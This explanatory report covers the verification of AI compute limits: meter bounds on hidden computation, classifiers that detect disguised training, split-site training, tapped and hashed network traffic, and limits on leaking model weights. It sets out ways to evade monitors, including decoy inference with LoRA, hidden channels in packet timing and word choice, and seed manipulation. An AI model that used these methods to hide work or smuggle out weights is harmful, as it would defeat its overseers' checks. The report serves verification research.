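The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. An honest developer could use up to 389 watts for this work, including 101 watts of overhead. A cheating developer could do the same work with 204 watts and use the other 184 (the figures are rounded) for 361 trillion covert operations a second. These would fit in the remaining 58% of the time, because the chip can perform 624 trillion operations a second at 8 bits.

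The 361 trillion hidden operations are 1.16 times the 312 trillion in the table. This ratio, β*, can exceed 1 because it is measured against the chip's capacity in 16-bit operations, while the covert operations are 8-bit and run twice as fast. If the covert work also had to be 16-bit, β* would be 0.66. Published peak speeds also overstate how much computation a developer can hide. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached, the 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and β* was 0.91.

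The worst case is close to ordinary practice. The company in the example runs its chips at 40% of peak, where the A100 formula gives 1.11. However, a chip that averages 40% of its peak may be occupied the whole time, much of it waiting for data, which would leave less free time for covert work than the formula assumes.

A verifier learns more from a meter at the extremes of declared use. A chip whose declared work runs at 100% of peak has no time for anything else, so β is zero. If the developer declares that a chip is switched on but idle, β is 0.26. If the developer says it has cut the power, the meter should read zero, and any other reading contradicts the claim. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers could probably check a full shutdown from the power draw and knowledge of any backup generators. A meter would therefore be much more useful under a treaty that stopped training by switching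 data centres off than under one that only limited the size of training runs.

### A cheating run that passed

The formula assumes that a developer can minimize overhead and the energy used by both declared and covert work at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried to cheat a meter, using a second A100.

The researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs. In the honest run, the chip did its declared work on values that take a lot of energy to process, then idled. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on values that take less energy, and the researchers added enough covert 8-bit work to make the total energy similar. A cheating run passed if it used less energy than the honest runs' average plus three standard deviations.

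| Declared work, share of capacity | Covert work that passed, share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

In each of these tests, the chip performed almost twice as many covert operations as declared ones. At the lowest level of declared work, the honest and cheating runs differed in energy use by only 0.9%. The largest attempt passed, but the repeat that used the most energy was only 0.86% below the threshold.

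The true worst case for an A100 under these conditions is therefore at least 0.41, and at most 1.16 if the measured ranges are wide enough. At the same level of declared work as the largest attempt, the formula gives a maximum of 0.72. The attempt fell short of this partly because none of its energy figures reached the ends of the measured ranges. Its programs also ran below the chip's peak speed, so the cheating run did not fit in the window when the declared work exceeded about 24% of capacity. Faster programs could probably hide more computation.

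The result measures how much arithmetic a developer can hide, which isn't the same as useful work. The covert operations used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In other tests, 8-bit work from a real language model used at least 2.54 pJ per operation. At that rate, the same spare energy would have powered only about 9% of the chip's capacity.

### What more the verifier would need to know

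A verifier can lower β* by learning more about the declared work or by ruling out some kinds of covert work. Each row of the table adds one piece of knowledge to those in the rows above it. The last column shows how long the company's 30,000 H100s would take to complete a covert run of 10²⁶ operations if the A100 figures also applied to H100s, which nobody has shown.

| Added knowledge | Condition | β* | Time to hide 10²⁶ operations |
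|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | The declared work really ran in that format | 1.16 | 33 days |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | The verifier observes the clock speed and where the chip keeps its data, and its own chips match the developer's to within 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 | 4 months |
| Type of covert work | Each covert operation costs at least 2.53 pJ, as in two language-model set-ups that the researchers measured | 0.071 | 18 months |
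| Overhead of a working chip | The chip holds a job's data in memory throughout and is never cold | 0.059 | 22 months |

Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier learns which values the chip multiplied. In the 16-bit tests, zeros used the least energy, while values like those in a real neural network used nearly as much as the most demanding pattern. A developer that trains a real model on real data at normal voltage therefore can't get near 1.10 pJ per operation. Getting near that figure would require declaring a job made largely of low-energy values, which a re-run would expose.

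The developer can also make genuine work use less energy by slowing the clock, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier re-runs a job on its own chips and measures 2.19 pJ per operation, the developer may have used only 1.46 pJ by running the same job at a lower clock speed. The verifier would then be uncertain by 0.73 pJ per operation instead of the assumed 0.05, and β* would be just under 1.

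Re-execution therefore gains almost nothing while the clock is unobserved. It would lower β* only from 1.16 to about 1, and the developer would have to expose its model and data to a re-run, however well protected.

Kimpson and colleagues mention three ways to learn the clock speed and say that none is ready to deploy. The chip could report its own clock speed in a signed message, but the verifier would have to trust the chip. The data centre could adopt a policy of fixed clock speeds, but someone would need to check that it complied. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions. However, the antenna would give the verifier much the same equipment that Xiao and colleagues used to reconstruct neural networks, so it could leak more than the power meter does. It would also have to work despite any jamming of hidden transmitters.

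Even with the clock known, the result β* = 0.34 depends on how closely the two sides' chips match. Energy use on three other A100s was within 2–3% of the original card's, but the researchers didn't compare different card models or cooling systems. If the mismatch were 0.2 pJ per operation, β* would be about 0.54.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on the assumption that the developer wants covert work to compute something useful. Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text in two configurations. Each operation used about five times as much energy as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy would allow about a fifth as much covert work. It seems reasonable to ignore covert multiplication by zero, which computes nothing. But a developer with an incentive to save energy might find useful operations that use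 less than 2.53 pJ each, and the researchers don't claim that this figure is a minimum.

They also consider a verifier that assumes the covert work is 16-bit, on the grounds that nobody could train a competitive model in 8-bit integers. This would reduce β* to 0.66 before re-execution and 0.23 after it. The assumption may be less safe on the H100, which also supports an 8-bit floating-point format that some developers already use for training.

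The overhead accounts for 0.040 of the final 0.059. A trusted instrument that measured the overhead directly could reduce β* to about 0.030.

Whether a limit of 0.059 is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. The company would need almost two years to hide 10²⁶ operations but less than a week to hide 10²⁴, MIRI's strict threshold. Weekly memory wipes would make the limit much more useful, because the company could put only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations into a hidden run before the next wipe.

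### How far the figures apply

All these values are for the A100. The formula would also work for an H100, but someone would have to measure that chip's energy use, and its β* could be quite different. Even on the A100, a dishonest developer might do better than 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the clock at the computing centre where they ran their tests, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz while they measured the energy used by declared work. A developer that controls its own clocks could probably do declared work with less than 1.10 pJ per operation, and perhaps covert work with less than 0.51 pJ.

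The energy readings came from the chip's own counter. This is acceptable in a laboratory where nobody is falsifying the readings, but the counter may not be very accurate. Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for it on the A100, so the 5% allowance comes from Nvidia's documentation for much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in power reading on the A100 and H100 covers only 25% of the running time. Nvidia doesn't say whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Any gaps should matter less here, because the chip repeated the same operation for about 1.5 seconds in each of the main energy measurements.

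A meter on the power cable would avoid these gaps, but its readings would also include losses in the power supply and some of the power used for cooling. The verifier would then be less certain about the overhead, which would raise β*.

Nobody has yet worked out the bound for a whole data centre. The developer can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips and which number formats to use on each, and Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question how to account for those choices. The times in the table above don't account for them and are calculated as if the company's cluster were 30,000 separate chips, each with a perfect meter.

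The calculation also uses only the total energy. A real chip can't change its power draw instantly or at will, so a verifier that examined how the readings change over time could probably rule out some of the cheating that a check of the total would miss.

Measuring time would also help, because it avoids converting joules into operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier count the hours in which the chips were active and check whether the declared work explains them, assuming that the developer used its chips efficiently. The verifier only needs to know whether a chip is in use, and a simple electricity meter on each server might be enough to show this.

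An honest developer may be less efficient than the verifier assumes. If the verifier assumes 50% of peak speed and the developer reaches 40%, the verifier will calculate that the declared run needed only 46 of the 58 days. The other 12 days will seem unexplained, and they are enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, although the developer has hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps in return for payment. In an agreement between rivals, this would mean that one side teaches the other to train models more efficiently.

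## Telling training from other work when the developer disguises it

Energy readings put only a loose limit on how many operations a chip performed. Changes in its power draw can also show what kind of work it was doing, which matters just as much for an agreement that allows inference but restricts training.

### The pattern that training leaves

Training, unlike inference, ends each cycle of forward and backward passes with an optimizer update, in which the chip uses the gradients to change the weights. The update needs little arithmetic for each number it uses, so the chip mostly moves data. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of an H200, the current was quieter during the update than in the phases around it, and more of its signal was at low frequencies.

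A snapshot of the chip's activity would not be enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 awkward kinds of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. Both teams therefore trained a classifier on readings that cover several seconds or more. The software summarizes each stretch of readings as a list of features, such as how much the power varies and how regularly it repeats. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classifies whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. For the second step, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory, so a developer can't evade it simply by running the chip at a level typical of inference.

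### What each accuracy figure measures

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and they disguised 421 of those. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they invented disguises that exploited weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it on the results.

The headline accuracy of 98.2% comes from a classifier fitted on four-fifths of the runs and tested on the rest. No run was in both sets, but runs with the same disguise were, so the figure mostly measures how well the classifier recognises disguises it has already seen. It detected 98.9% of the AI training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other workloads as training.

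To test unfamiliar disguises, the researchers left each family out of the classifier's training in turn and then tested it on that family. Average detection was 95.2% across 18 families. It fell to 92.2% when they added two families that they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. One of those two, which combined LoRA with a large amount of decoy inference, had the lowest detection rate, 42.6%. This worst result is more informative than the average because a developer would not choose its disguise at random.

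The table shows the share of disguised training that each version of the classifier detected as the two sides took turns.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Classifier from the previous round | Retrained without this disguise | Retrained with this disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
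| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4 | Combining disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The reassuring results in the last column depend on labelled examples of the disguise, which a cheating developer would not give the verifier. The third column is closer to what a verifier would face when a new disguise first came into use. In every round, at least one disguise hid a good deal of training from the existing classifier.

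Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage in the case that matters most, training on several chips, because it creates extra traffic that is hard to hide. Their results with up to eight chips support this. But they devised the multi-chip disguises in round 4, before the attacker had seen the inside of the classifier. They also wrote all the disguises in ordinary AI software, without trying low-level programs that control the chip more directly. All the figures depend on genuine telemetry, which a developer that controls the server could replace.

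Measuring power at the wall as well as on the graphics card could help detect some disguises. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the card's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer normally drew 68–80 watts while the card was working, but it drew 180–230 watts with several of the disguises because the main processor was doing part of the work needed to produce them. The card's telemetry did not record this extra work.

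### Disguises against a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy is for undisguised work on models the classifier had not been trained on. Their 930 ordinary recordings included inference in which the model only read text and never generated any. They then made 680 recordings of disguised training on the same H200 and tested a "hardened" classifier, whose training data included other disguises but not the one being tested. They measured the overhead of each disguise on four of the models, relative to ordinary training of all the weights.

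| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the update into smaller pieces | 28–56% | At least 99% |
| Throttling the training | 39–42% | At least 99% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 48–56% | At least 99% |
| Mixing decoy inference with LoRA | 34–69% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

These slowdowns might deter a company in a commercial race but probably not a government that expected a military advantage. If they also applied to large clusters, the 58-day run in the earlier example would take 81 to 189 days.

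In both experiments, the hardest disguise to detect used LoRA, which adapts an existing model and can't train one from scratch. Failing to detect it could matter less under a treaty that restricts only the training of new models than under MIRI's proposed treaty, which would also ban fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ operations.

The classifier failed on the LoRA disguise because the update takes up only about 1% of a five-second recording, or roughly 50 milliseconds, which is too short to change features calculated over the whole recording. The added rule looks for a single brief dip in the current with most of its signal at low frequencies. If it finds one in a recording that the classifier has labelled as inference, it changes the label to training.

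Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that the rule added no false alarms among their ordinary recordings. When they calibrated the threshold on some of those recordings and tested it on the others, the rule added some false alarms.

### Would the rule survive the next disguise?

Leaving out a whole disguise tests whether a classifier has learned something about training itself or only memorised particular tricks. This is a harder test than leaving out individual runs, and the classifiers did well on most of it. But the researchers devised the disguise before testing a finished classifier on it, whereas a determined opponent would study the finished classifier and then devise a disguise to fool it.

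Gargiulo and Kulp's rule has an advantage here because it relies on detecting the update, which training can't do without. But the mathematics of training doesn't fix how deep the dip is or how long it lasts, and a developer that knew the rule would try to make the update less conspicuous. Another of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises already divides the update into pieces, though without much decoy inference around them. They describe the signature as distinct for the set-ups they studied, and they report the rule's benefit only for the disguise that prompted it. Nobody has published a test of the rule against a disguise designed to beat it, and given what happened in Rahman and Tajdari's rounds, detection probably wouldn't stay at 98%.

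The forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* responds to their study by assuming by default that the opponent knows the classifier. It recommends publishing the method but keeping secret when the verifier measures and which samples it draws. This secrecy should help against a developer that trains only between measurements, but much less against one that disguises its training all the time.

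### Looking for anything undeclared

A verifier could instead learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, which would require no examples of disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The software learned from three permitted activities (reading prompts, generating text and idling). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

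Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on his own recordings. The hardened version caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version without hardening mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed one of the three hidden runs completely. The two teams used different equipment, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training a classifier on more disguises can make it mislabel ordinary work, such as the prompt reading that every chatbot does.

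Learning only the declared work creates a different weakness, because the verifier has to record that work on the developer's chips. If the recordings leave out a permitted activity, the software raises the alarm almost constantly while that activity runs, which makes the mistake obvious. A more dangerous failure occurs if the developer manages to train during the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting the best-hidden run and still raised no alarms on permitted work. The verifier can check for this by running some training of its own, but ordinary, unhidden training would be a poor test because the spoiled software still flagged more than 99% of it.

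Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights and did not test LoRA with decoy inference or an opponent that adapts to the detector. A commercial service might run dozens of models under changing demand, and the verifier would need recordings of them all, probably from several days. In one check, software that had learned from a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same activity on other days.

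Also, an alarm in this scheme means only that the work was undeclared. The software was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, so a cloud company would have to declare its customers' weather simulations as well as its chatbots.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a verifier judges each of 100,000 chips once a minute. That makes 144 million judgements a day, so a classifier that raises one false alarm per million judgements would produce 144 false alarms a day.

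The classifiers tested so far are much less reliable than that. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 4.4 million false alarms a day. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip running only permitted work, which would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single alarm and the chip was idle for all but half an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent judgements of honest work with no false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's whole test contained about 26,000 judgements.

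Investigators couldn't follow up millions of alarms, but they could monitor the total. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, 100,000 chips used honestly would produce about 3,060 alarms a minute. If the developer trained on 1,000 of them with a disguise that the classifier detects 48% of the time, the total would rise by about 450. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 110 if the classifier's errors on different chips were independent. But the total would also rise by 440 if honest customers' work became slightly harder to classify and the false-alarm rate rose to 3.5%.

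### Why repeated looks help less than they seem to

If a classifier detects a disguise with probability d in each window, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one detection in m windows is

P = 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ

With ten windows and d = 0.48, the weakest of Gargiulo and Kulp's results, P is 99.9% if each window is an independent chance of detection. But a developer that finds a good disguise will use it throughout the run, so the classifier receives much the same pattern each time. In the extreme case, 48% might mean that the classifier always detects 48% of disguised runs and never detects the others, so checking more windows would not catch any more runs.

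In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's electricity supply that takes at least two readings a second. When many chips train one model, they all compute at the same time and then all exchange gradients, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The detection software tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings.

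Of eight disguises, only varying the amount of work between updates hid training in most five-minute windows. Its strongest form escaped detection in 73% of them. The chances of detection in different windows were not independent, because each simulated run kept its own basic rhythm all day and some rhythms were much easier to hide than others. With an independent 27% chance in each window, a day of monitoring would almost certainly have exposed every run. Instead, the researchers' test had flagged 87% of the 200 runs after 24 hours, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. They calculate that it would never flag 25 of the others, however long the monitoring continued.

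In small experiments, disguised training took 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings for it. A developer might avoid this extra computation by placing batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm. The simulation didn't include batteries, and a site may have them anyway to protect the power grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the batteries, or on the batteries themselves, which would charge and discharge in the same rhythm. Honest work can also have a similar rhythm, for example on servers that only process prompts. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

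### Dividing a run between providers or sites

A developer can also divide a large run into parts that each look too small to matter. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where money launderers split up their transactions to avoid regulation.

Until recently, splitting a training run across sites was impractical because the chips had to exchange gradients at every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally combines it with the others, which often cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. In one run over the internet, the sites synchronised every 38 minutes. These methods weaken Scher and Thiergart's idea of placing groups of chips behind links too slow for exchanging gradients in order to tell training from inference.

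When a developer splits a training run across sites, each site still runs the forward pass, backward pass and update, so a classifier on the chips should work as well as before. But if the law applies only to large runs, someone has to add the parts together. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes this as fairly easy when one cloud company hosts all the parts and difficult when several do. It proposes a system that would let the companies compare records without exposing their customers' business. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic about detection under assumptions about cloud companies' capabilities that they consider realistic. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this approach depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own chips, so a good disguise would defeat it.

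Classifiers can't detect training at sites that have no instruments. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that keeps every site at or below the computing power of 16 H100s, the limit above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and the training run can take about two years.

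| Size of run, in operations | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | About 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The sizes account for the efficiency lost by dividing the work. The last column also accounts for each site's limited memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than it would like. The larger figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The largest real run of this kind that he cites used 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

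Rahman doubts that watching internet traffic would expose such a network. A site could take part in a training run above 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 megabits a second, less than an average American household connection can carry, and could vary its traffic to avoid a recognisable pattern. He has more confidence in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting the memory as well as the computing power of unregistered sites.

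MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that inspecting one site may turn up evidence that leads to the rest. It argues that inspections and the other methods it describes together make it "highly unlikely" for the operation to stay secret. This is convincing for a network of 4,706 sites, which would need tens of thousands of chips and a large staff, but less convincing for a run at MIRI's 10²⁴ limit, which would need only two rooms and 32 chips.

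## Committing to evidence and checking random samples

The text and files that enter and leave the servers are stronger evidence than power draw or telemetry, because the verifier can test them by re-running the computation. But they include customers' conversations, so in Cankaya's design the developer keeps them and the verifier receives only their hashes, or fingerprints.

### One request from the tap to the verdict

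Suppose a customer asks the company's chatbot for a recipe.

1. The request reaches a group of servers through a cable with a network tap on it, and the answer leaves by the same cable. The tap copies everything that passes, including file transfers and other customers' requests, without interpreting any of it.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and sends out only the hashes. The developer and the verifier both store them and note when they arrived. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because it could hide information in their last digits.
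3. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap sent out nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which job.
4. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the developer has to produce the original traffic and the details of the computation, such as the model and software it used.
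5. Computers in an isolated auditing environment confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, piece the request and answer back together, and run the model on the request again. They can also check whether the rules allowed the work.
6. The auditing environment releases a short verdict. If it finds nothing wrong, this can be just the list of hashes that the verifier picked.

The developer needs the manifest because a batch of packets rarely matches one job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of a tap that hashes 150 packets at a time. If one answer fills 120 packets and the next fills 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. To meet a challenge on that hash, the developer has to produce both. Larger batches mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each challenge.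 With one hash a month, the auditing environment would have to repeat a month's work.

### What a hash guarantees

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a record of any length into a 256-bit hash. Finding two different records with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A Bitcoin-mining chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ years, so the developer can't replace a record after the verifier has its hash. But the hash doesn't show that the record is true. The tap shows what data passed through the cable, but the verifier can test the developer's account of how its chips produced that data only by re-executing the computation.

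A record can't be calculated from its hash, but anyone can guess the record and check whether the hash matches. AI services often send an answer one token at a time, in packets that are otherwise predictable. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the verifier could hash every possible packet in advance, then use the hashes to look up each token as it is sent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one mining chip could try every sequence of nearly four tokens in a month, or about seven tokens if only 1,000 are plausible at each point in a sentence. They recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

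Longer records help only if their content is hard to predict. A chatbot's standard refusal or a publicly available file remains guessable at any length. Cryptographers usually solve this by adding randomness. The commitment becomes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function, m the record and r a 256-bit random number that the developer stores with the record and the verifier doesn't know. The verifier would have to guess r as well as m, which is hopeless even if m is a single word. When the auditing environment checks the record, the developer supplies both. The tap would need a supply of these numbers that the verifier's equipment couldn't leak.

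### A tap that neither side has to trust

Each side has reason to distrust a tap that the other built. The verifier's tap could send out the developer's secrets among the hashes, and the developer's tap could hash invented traffic. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each side its own processor and connecting the two with fibre splitters. A splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a cable into identical copies. It contains no electronics, so inspectors from both sides can check it under a microscope.

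The verifier's processor hashes the traffic, and a splitter gives the developer a copy of the output to compare with its own hashes. The processor might still hide a signal in the timing or brightness of its light pulses, so the hashes pass through a device belonging to the developer, which receives them and resends them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed them.

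The developer could also hide messages in the packets that carry customers' answers. Every packet has a header with fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, such as port numbers. A filter, known as an active warden, overwrites these fields. The new values must be unpredictable, because outsiders could otherwise hijack connections. If either side chose them alone, it would gain a hidden channel. So each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the filter combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

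Some hidden signals would survive this filtering. The capacities below are Cankaya and colleagues' estimates.

| Hidden signal | Capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second on a 100-gigabit link | Fixed number of packets for each connection |
| Order in which packets from different connections leave | Potentially very high | Fixed order |
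| Fake hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day from 200,000 chips | Comparing the failure rate with the normal one |
| Choice of words in the model's answers | About 40 million bits a second from 200,000 chips, even with approximate re-execution | Exact re-execution |

Storage would be a minor cost. If 100,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second and sent every token in its own packet, the developer would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. The company with 30,000 chips would pay about €7 million. Cankaya and colleagues consider these figures a pessimistic upper limit, since compression and fuller packets would greatly reduce the storage needed.

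This tap covers only the traffic that enters and leaves the data centre, so it doesn't stop covert work inside. It also does nothing about messages hidden in customers' requests. Checking a declared training run would require either one perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the internal cables that carry gradients. According to Cankaya, those cables carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record random samples of it.

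### How many records to check

The verifier can re-run only a small share of the records, but a small share can be enough. The formula for opening servers at random also applies here. If a fraction f of the records is false, meaning that the declared computation did not produce the recorded output, n random checks find at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Records are much cheaper to check than servers, so n can be much larger.

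| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records isn't in the formula, so 3,000 checks are as informative about a trillion records as about a million. But the same fraction of a larger fleet's output is more computation. In a year, 0.1% of the output of the company's 30,000 chips is 3.8 × 10²³ operations, which is below MIRI's strict limit of 10²⁴. With ten times as many chips, 0.1% would be nearly four times the limit. To have a 95% chance of exposing a 10²⁴ run, the verifier would need about 1,140 checks a year for the smaller fleet and 11,400 for the larger one. For a run at the 10²⁶ limit on the smaller fleet, ten checks would be enough.

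*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates how much computation the checks would take. Re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 at 40% of its peak could do this in under three hours. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 ordinary processors could also do it in a day, if imitating the AI chip's exact arithmetic multiplies the work by ten.

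These checks should deter a covert adversary if

P × L > G

where L is what the developer loses if the verifier catches it and G is what it expects to gain. At 95% detection, the loss has to be only about 5% larger than the gain. With 100 checks and 0.1% of records false, it has to be more than ten times as large.

This condition assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even after exposure. If exposure comes early enough to stop the covert run, the developer gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes P × L > (1 − P) × G. At 95% detection, any loss above one-nineteenth of the gain would deter cheating, so a prompt check deters much better than a late one. Late checks still have some value, because the verifier can recheck old hashes with better software, and the developer can't know in advance what that software will detect.

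### What the formula takes for granted

The verifier must choose records after the developer has committed to them, and the developer must not be able to predict the choice. If the developer knew which 3,000 records the verifier would pick, it could safely falsify all the others. But a verifier that chose freely could pick the records most likely to contain something valuable. The two sides could probably prevent both problems by choosing records the way they choose random numbers for the packet filter.

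The records also need to represent similar amounts of work. Suppose that one record in a million is false but accounts for 0.1% of the fleet's arithmetic. Then 3,000 random checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. The verifier can correct for differences in size by choosing each record with probability proportional to its declared amount of computation.

The most demanding assumption is that the records are complete. Cankaya treats a missing record as a failure, since otherwise the developer could claim to have lost the incriminating ones. Even an honest developer would need spare copies, because disks fail. But sampling can't reveal work that never produced a record, such as a computation whose results stay on the servers. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the chips had no time left for anything else. This is true only if the declared work fills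 the chips' time, and as the A100 calculation showed, a chip that averages 40% of its peak may have a lot of spare capacity. Cankaya's system therefore adds memory wipes and an account of how busy each chip was.

### Measuring what the re-run can't explain

Re-execution usually ends in a pass or a fail. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, would instead measure how well a permitted computation predicts the output. If the permitted computation gives an output the probability p, that output leaves

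−log₂(p) bits

unexplained. An output that the computation predicts with certainty leaves nothing unexplained, and one with a probability of one half leaves one bit.

This number limits how much information the developer can smuggle out. To be able to send any one of K messages, the developer needs K different outputs. Their probabilities under the permitted computation can't add up to more than 1, so they average at most 1/K. If the developer uses all K outputs equally often, the outputs leave at least log₂(K) bits unexplained on average. To send more, the developer therefore has to use outputs that the permitted computation predicts less well.

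Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second and the re-run gives each one a probability of 0.99. Each token leaves 0.0145 bits unexplained, or about 14,500 bits a second in total. At that rate, a gigabyte (8 billion bits) could leak in about six days.

| Probability of each token | Unexplained bits a second | Time to send a gigabyte | Time to send the 500 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
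| 0.9 | 152,000 | 15 hours | 1.7 years |
| 0.99 | 14,500 | 6.4 days | 17 years |
| 0.999 | 1,440 | 64 days | 176 years |

A large service would leak the weights faster. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the company's 30,000 chips would send out 60 million tokens a second. Even with a probability of 0.99 for each token, the weights could be leaked in about 106 days.

The developer might concentrate its message in a few outputs and hope the verifier doesn't pick them. A token can carry about 17.6 bits if the re-run can't predict it at all, so a gigabyte would fit in fewer than one in a thousand of the tokens sent over those six days. If the verifier checked 3,000 random tokens in that time, it would still have a better than 90% chance of finding one that carried part of the message.

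To predict tokens this well, a re-run has to reproduce choices that look random. Language models pick each token partly by chance, using numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) repeat those choices by reusing the original seed, which they say the verifier has to know. The developer must not be able to choose the seed after reading a request, because it could then try many seeds and keep one whose answer happened to carry its message.

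On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through ordinary traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits a token, equivalent to a probability of 0.93, which is noticeably worse than in the example above. At 60 million tokens a second, this rate would leak the weights in about 15 days.

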